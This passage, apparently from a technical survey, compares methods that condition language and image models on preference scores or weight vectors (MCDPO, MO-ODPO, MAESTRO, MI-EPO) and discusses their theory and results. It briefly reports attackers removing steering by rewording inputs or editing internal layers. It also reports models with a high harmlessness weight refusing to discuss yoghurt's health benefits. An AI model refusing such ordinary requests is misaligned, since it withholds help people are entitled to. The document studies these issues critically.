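| Mancelle-3B, features set from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, features set from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style levels | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Pythia, plain instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |

Prompting alone was far weaker, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct keeping only 26% of its concept score after rewording. When attackers could optimise the input numerically instead of using real words, Mancelle-3B kept at least 81% and the two Pythia versions kept 33% to 42%. A smaller Mancelle model also held up better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

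Before any attack, though, the Pythia model with plain instructions expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B. Mancelle-3B also scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen, which had far more training. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating the same data nearly ten times. They did this partly because labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining itself. Attackers who could write directly into the model's internal layers were still able to remove most of the steering.

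Mancelle's features describe what a text is about and how it reads, whereas SteerLM and RiC request a level of quality. The experiments show that a separate input can keep influencing the model even when the text conflicts with it, but they don't test whether a model pretrained in this way would give better answers when someone asks for a high score.

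## Giving preference optimisation outcomes or weights as inputs

SteerLM and RiC train a model to imitate scored responses. A developer can also use DPO with outcomes or weights as an extra input, so that the model learns which of two responses suits that input better. Researchers have tried outcomes on each criterion, mainly for image generators, and weight vectors for language models.

### Conflicting pairs

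If a labeller prefers A to C in the electrical-repair example, DPO makes the whole of A more likely, including the dangerous instructions. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) defines a conflicting pair by the difference in score on a criterion,

$$\Delta s=s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l).$$

A pair conflicts if $\Delta s$ is negative, and the conflict rate is the share of pairs that conflict. When A wins against C, $\Delta s$ for harmlessness is −1.5.

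*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) argues that DPO's limitation is structural, because a single binary comparison discards information about trade-offs. This loss does prevent anyone from changing the trade-off later, but DPO can still learn one fixed trade-off from conflicting pairs. Whichever of A and C a labeller prefers, the label conflicts with one of the criteria, yet if labellers weight both criteria equally, DPO still learns the correct combined gap of 0.25 in C's favour.

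Training only on conflicting pairs is more dangerous. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 1 on each of two criteria, and labellers care about the sum of the two scores. In half the pairs, one response is better on both criteria and labellers choose it 88.1% of the time. Keeping only conflicting pairs discards those choices and keeps only the 11.9% where they chose the worse response. In the other half, each response is better on one criterion and the labels split evenly, so the remaining data as a whole favour responses that are worse on both criteria.

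### Win, tie and loss marks

Images have similar trade-offs, since the prettier of two pictures may leave out something the prompt asked for. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, propose a method called MCDPO (multi reward conditional DPO). This is a different Jang from the one behind personalised soups. MCDPO compares the two images on every criterion and records a mark,

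$$\gamma_i(y_1,y_2)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)\big),$$

which is 1 if the first image wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. The list of marks, $\gamma$, becomes an input to the model. Write $h(y\mid\gamma)$ for the implicit reward when the model receives these marks, and let $\gamma$ be the winner's marks against the loser. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h(y_w\mid\gamma)-h(y_l\mid\gamma)\big)+\log\sigma\big(h(y_l\mid-\gamma)-h(y_w\mid-\gamma)\big)\Big].$$

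The second term uses the same pair in reverse. For A and C, the first term makes A more likely when the input is "win on helpfulness, lose on harmlessness". The second makes C more likely when the input is "lose on helpfulness, win on harmlessness", so neither term treats A as better in every respect.

The training data come from Pick-a-Pic v2, a set of one million image pairs with human labels. One mark comes from the human label, and the others come from four scoring models: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP (which measures how well an image matches its prompt), and two predictors of human preferences, HPSv2 and PickScore.

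Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps. DPO for these models replaces the log-probabilities with a measure of how accurately the trained and reference models predict the noise in each image. MCDPO represents the marks as words and feeds them into the model through extra layers. It first trains only these layers, by having the model reconstruct preferred images from their marks, and then trains the whole model with the MCDPO loss.

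During training, MCDPO also turns some marks into ties at random: 15% of CLIP marks and 20% of those from each of the other three scoring models, but never the human mark. Without this step, training favoured aesthetics, which is easier to learn. The model's win rate against the original model was then 96.0% on aesthetics, up from 91.8% with the step, and 49.2% on CLIP, down from 57.6%.

To generate an image, the user requests a win on every criterion. The sampler compares the steps the model would take for "win" and for "lose", and pushes the image further in the direction from "lose" to "win".

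### Does DPO's optimum still apply?

Jang and colleagues argue that, at the optimum, the implicit reward for marks $\gamma$ equals

$$\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

plus a constant. If so, the winner of each training pair leads by $\sum_i w_i|\Delta_i|$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap on criterion $i$. Since this is never negative, they conclude that the labels are consistent with Bradley-Terry and that DPO's optimality result applies.

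But for that result to hold, the gap must have the right sign and the lower-scoring response must win as often as Bradley-Terry predicts. For A and C with equal weights, the claimed gap is $0.5\times1+0.5\times1.5=1.25$, so under Bradley-Terry C should win 22.3% of the time when the marks are "win, lose". In MCDPO's training data, C never wins with those marks, because the marks already determine the winner. As with any one-sided labels under DPO, the fitted gap then grows without limit.

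The human label doesn't restore the randomness. Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the MCDPO loss only reorders its two terms, so the labeller's choice affects the loss only as one of the five marks. Labellers could still disagree, but a single win or loss from a scoring model is enough to determine the winner. If training drops each mark independently, it drops all four scoring models' marks in only about 0.1% of examples.

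The weights $w_i$ don't appear in the loss either. Any score that rises with helpfulness and falls with harmlessness ranks A above C for the marks "win, lose", whatever the weights. The model can therefore learn from the data which direction to move in on each criterion, but not how much each criterion should count. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not hold exactly and attribute this to the limited capacity of the layers that process the marks, but unlimited capacity would make the infinite gaps worse.

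Asking for "win, win" at the time of use departs further from the theory. Every pair in the repair example conflicts, so those marks never occur together in training. Dropping marks helps, because "win, tie" still ranks A above C and "tie, win" ranks C above A. The model can then learn each criterion separately, but it has to generalise to combine them.

### Errors in the marks

MCDPO assumes that the scoring models' scores are accurate. In the training data, the human label has a correlation of 0.26 with PickScore, 0.13 with CLIP, 0.10 with HPSv2 and 0.01 with the aesthetic score. Jang and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that human preference and aesthetics conflict, but a correlation near zero could equally mean that the aesthetic predictor is inaccurate or that it measures something the labellers didn't care about.

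The conflict rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Keeping only conflict-free pairs meant discarding 82% of the pairs, but inaccurate scorers can produce a high conflict rate without any real trade-off. If each of the five marks were a coin toss, about 94% of pairs would contain a conflict.

Jang and colleagues tested random errors by reversing 10% or 20% of the marks on each criterion, which lowered the average win rate by only about one point. Random errors mostly cancel out, but consistent bias does not. For example, a scorer that always favoured bright colours would teach the model to produce brighter images whenever its input specified a win. The researchers acknowledge that the accuracy of the scoring models limits how good the results can be.

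### The equal-data test

The main comparison trained each version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same number of pairs, 18% of the dataset. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each scorer scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's. ImageReward and MPS also predict human preferences.

| Training | Aesthetics | CLIP | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | MPS | Average |
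|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.6 | 60.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs | 84.1 | 62.8 | 85.7 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MCDPO | 91.8 | 57.6 | 93.4 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 57.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 83.2 | 56.0 | 89.4 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

MCDPO's lead over DPO trained on conflict-free pairs is smaller than its lead over ordinary DPO, and it depends on which scorers are counted. The first four scorers also supplied training marks. MCDPO led by 3.7 and 0.1 points on the two that didn't, but trailed by 5.2 points on CLIP.

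Filtering alone produced 12.0 of the 14.4 points that separate MCDPO from ordinary DPO. It probably removes many mistaken labels as well as conflicts, since it keeps a pair only if the label matches the scores from all four scoring models. However, a developer must collect more than five pairs for each one kept.

MCDPO's advantage is clearest on conflicting pairs, where it scored 77.0 and DPO scored 59.0. Part of DPO's decline comes from excluding the pairs where the labeller and all the scorers agree. Jang and colleagues also report that DPO's implicit reward agreed with the aesthetic score on only 35% of pairs where people chose the less aesthetic image. On those pairs, a single score that agrees with people must disagree with the aesthetic predictor, so the result they call degradation means that DPO agreed with the human labels 65% of the time, leaving ties aside.

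Some of MCDPO's gain is also unrelated to conflicts between criteria. When the researchers used the same architecture with only the human mark, so no criteria could conflict, the average was still 73.5, or 6.8 points above DPO. The extra push at sampling also contributes. In a version with a separate setting for that push, raising its strength from 1 to 7.5 increased the average win rate from 74.5% to 79.8%.

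People also preferred MCDPO's images. On 100 prompts, its average rank among five models was 2.14, where 1 is best, compared with 2.90 for the runner-up and 3.28 for DPO. The human evaluation didn't include DPO trained on conflict-free pairs, which was the closest competitor.

The marks can also change while the model is generating an image. The overall layout forms in the early steps and fine detail in the later ones. Requesting a tie on aesthetics for the first 25 of 50 steps and a win for the rest raised the CLIP win rate from 57.6% to 59.6% without lowering the average. Ordinary DPO still scored higher, at 60.4%.

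### Weight vectors in the prompt

Marks have only three values, so a user who wants slightly more help and slightly less caution can't say so with marks alone. Weight vectors allow finer requests. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, introduced a method for this called MO-ODPO. Unlike MODPO, which needs a new model for every weight vector, it trains one model for all of them. Each training step works as follows:

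1. Draw a weight vector at random and write it at the start of the prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Generate two responses with the current model.
3. Score both responses on every criterion, using reward models that don't see the weights.
4. Label the response with the higher weighted sum as the winner.
5. Update the model with the ordinary DPO loss.

The reward models can come from separate datasets, so no pair needs human labels on every criterion.

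To learn how to use the weights, the model needs conflicting pairs, in which each response is better on one criterion and the winner depends on the weights. If one response is better on both criteria, it wins under every weight vector, and the model learns nothing about how to use them. Response A scores 1 higher than C on helpfulness and 1.5 lower on harmlessness, so A wins only if helpfulness has a weight above $1.5/(1+1.5)=0.6$.

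Like MCDPO, MO-ODPO uses deterministic labels, so the response with the higher weighted sum wins however small the gap. If training on the repair prompt continued indefinitely, the model would converge on B for helpfulness weights below one third, on C between one third and 0.6, and on A above 0.6. The MORLHF optimum changes gradually with the weights. In practice, an MO-ODPO model can also change gradually, because different prompts and pairs switch at different weights and training stops early, but a weight of 0.7 still doesn't mean the same thing in the two methods.

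The later paper *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes MO-ODPO using yet another rule, a weighted sum of DPO losses with a separate winner for each criterion. On a conflicting pair, this works as if a share $w$ of the labels favoured the more helpful response, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. The gap in implicit reward that minimises the loss is then $\log(w/(1-w))$, however much the scores differ. The table compares A's lead over C in implicit reward under each rule.

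| Weight on helpfulness | MORLHF optimum | Ranking by the weighted sum | Weighted sum of DPO losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.75 | C ahead without limit | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | C ahead without limit | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | A ahead without limit | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | A ahead without limit | 2.20 |

### How well MO-ODPO works

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, using Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries. They compared responses at 11 weight vectors. MO-ODPO produced a better Pareto front than RiC, rewarded soups and a version that used reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt. Soups of models trained with online DPO reached higher scores on each criterion alone, but their trade-offs between criteria were worse.

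Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 responses at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It chose MO-ODPO more often than each alternative, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The reinforcement learning version came closest, so the advantage over soups probably comes largely from training on intermediate weights.

MO-ODPO also did about as well as models trained with online DPO for five fixed weight vectors, which needed 2.5 times as much compute in total. However, its responses were longer than the other methods'. Subtracting a small penalty for length brought the fronts much closer together, although MO-ODPO remained ahead. Each result came from a single training run.

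The weights sampled in training had a large effect. Gupta and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random numbers that add up to 1. The draws are mostly balanced when its parameter $\alpha$ is above 1, mostly extreme when it is below 1, and evenly spread when it equals 1. On dialogue, a low $\alpha$ gave a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, a high $\alpha$ made the responses cluster around one compromise, whatever weights the user requested. The best values of $\alpha$ were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries.

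### Which weights to train on

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, try to remove this tuning. Their method, MAESTRO, lets the distribution of weights change during training. If $J_w(\pi)$ is the average weighted reward of model $\pi$ when the prompt requests weights $w$, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\min_\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi)\big].$$

The Dirichlet distribution now has one parameter per criterion. In each round, MAESTRO draws a small batch of weight vectors, generates responses and checks which weights gave low weighted scores. It shifts the distribution towards those weights, then trains the model with PPO on fresh draws. For this check, it replaces raw scores with approximate ranks within the batch, so that a criterion with larger numbers doesn't dominate. The prompts are plain instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful",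 followed by a description of each criterion.

However, a low weighted score doesn't always mean the model needs more training. In the repair example, the best possible weighted score is 2 when only one criterion counts, but 1.2 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6. MAESTRO would therefore keep returning to the middle weights even if the model achieved the best possible score there. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but the developer would have to know that score for every weight vector.

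The results were still good. The table gives averages over five runs with Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores lies below the front, so higher is better.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Lowest weighted score, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Lowest weighted score, humorous and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
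| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |

Bone Soups averages models that were each trained on a mixture of criteria, and Panacea puts the preference weights into the model's layers instead of the prompt. Training took 9.0 GPU-hours for MAESTRO, 18.5 for rewarded soups and 101.9 for MORLHF, which needed 11 runs. On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had nearly the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47), but Bone Soups performed better when each method was judged at its worst weight vector.

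The fairest test of the changing distribution compares MAESTRO with the same method using fixed distributions. The difference was modest on harmlessness and helpfulness, so much of MAESTRO's advantage over other methods on that pair probably comes from training one model with reinforcement learning across many weights. The difference was larger on humour and helpfulness. Of the three fixed distributions, the one with mostly balanced weights worked best on the first pair and worst on the second, so the changing distribution mainly saves the developer from searching for a good fixed one.

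### Keeping the responses distinct

A model can take the weights as input and still give much the same answer whatever they are. Lee and colleagues saw this when they reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B. After four epochs, the model's responses were still close together on the Pareto front, even with the rewards on a common scale. They attribute this to their setting, in which they trained only a small set of added parameters, and not to a flaw in the method. If the starting model rarely produces two responses that make different trade-offs, changing the weights rarely changes which response is preferred.

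Xie and colleagues add a second loss to keep the responses apart. Their method, MI-EPO, takes a response $y$ that the model wrote for weights $w^+$ and draws another weight vector $w^-$ at random. The added loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(y,w^+)-g(y,w^-)\big),$$

where $g$ is the implicit reward for the response under the given weights. Training holds the first term fixed, so this loss only makes the response less likely under $w^-$. If it succeeds, one could look at a response and guess which weights the user had requested.

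In a safety test with Alpaca-7B, the added loss raised hypervolume from 1.54 to 2.70 and cut the spread of scores among responses to the same weights from 0.62 to 0.29. With Qwen3-8B, hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98 for two criteria and from 3.12 to 5.84 for three. The baseline was the version of MO-ODPO that sums weighted losses. It differs from the tested method only in lacking the added loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of that loss.

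But responses to different weights shouldn't always differ. The best answer to "What is the capital of France?" is the same for anyone, and a request with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 should usually get an answer similar to one with 0.6 and 0.4. The added loss discourages similar answers in both cases. A developer could reduce the harm by comparing responses only when the weight vectors are far apart, or only on prompts where the criteria conflict.

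### Letting the context choose the trade-off

A developer can also condition the reward model instead of the language model. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes conditional online RLHF, in which a single reward model applies different preferences depending on a condition in its input. The condition makes part of the hidden context visible to the reward model. Suppose half the labels for A and C concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. An ordinary reward model would pool them and score C higher by 0.17. A conditional one could learn to score A higher by 1 for helpfulness and C higher by 1.5 for harmlessness.

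This conditioning separates the criteria without requiring a reward model for each. Somebody still has to choose which criterion to condition on for a given prompt, and the method can't distinguish the preferences of people who disagree within the same condition. The online part of the method collects new feedback over several rounds to correct the reward model as the language model learns to exploit it.

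Another option is to predict the weights from the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, argue that users often don't know the right balance, for example when they ask for advice on a sensitive political topic. They train a small network to supply it. For each preferred response in a dataset, they score every criterion and convert the scores into target weights,

$$w_k^*=\frac{e^{r_k(x,y_w)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j(x,y_w)/\tau}},$$

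where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The network learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. A developer can use them during training, or as a default when the user doesn't specify any.

The formula gives a criterion a large weight when the preferred response scores highly on it, even if the criterion is unimportant. Nearly every poem about spring is harmless, so harmlessness would get a large weight although it has no bearing on which poem people prefer. The weights also depend on each reward model's arbitrary zero. If C is the preferred repair answer and $\tau=1$, its scores of 1 and 1.5 give harmlessness a weight of 0.62. Adding 2 to all the harmlessness scores would raise the weight to 0.92. The formula also ignores the rejected response, which would be more informative because people reveal what they care about when they accept a loss on one criterion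 for a gain on another.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the weight network and the language model together. The language model generates responses using the predicted weights and learns to imitate the highest-scoring ones. The weight network then changes its predictions to make those responses more probable, while staying close to target weights from the same kind of formula. This favours weights that the current language model can easily follow, which may not be the weights people would choose.

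### Who sets the weights, and whether the model follows them

A user who sets the weights can express a personal preference, but can also turn harmlessness down to zero. MO-ODPO and MAESTRO train on weights that cover the whole range, so the model learns to disregard harm when the prompt sets the harmlessness weight to zero. If a developer never wants harmlessness to count for less than half, leaving lower weights out of training would be safer.

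A model may receive weights that were left out of its training, and there is some evidence that conditioned models generalise. MCDPO trained only on conflicting pairs produced good images when given a complete set of wins, which its training had never included, though dropping marks had exposed it to combinations of wins and ties. Lee and colleagues changed only the criteria named in MAESTRO's prompt, from harmlessness and helpfulness to humour and helpfulness or the reverse. The model's scores covered four to five times the base model's range with the same prompts.

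However, MO-ODPO failed under some ways of sampling weights during training. On dialogue, a model rarely trained with balanced weights responded to them much as it did to extreme ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that weights can guide a model's responses but can't guarantee the outcome.

Even a model that follows the given outcomes or weights perfectly is only following the reward models' scores. In MAESTRO's tests on Anthropic's data, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yoghurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training had rewarded such refusals, while another penalised them.
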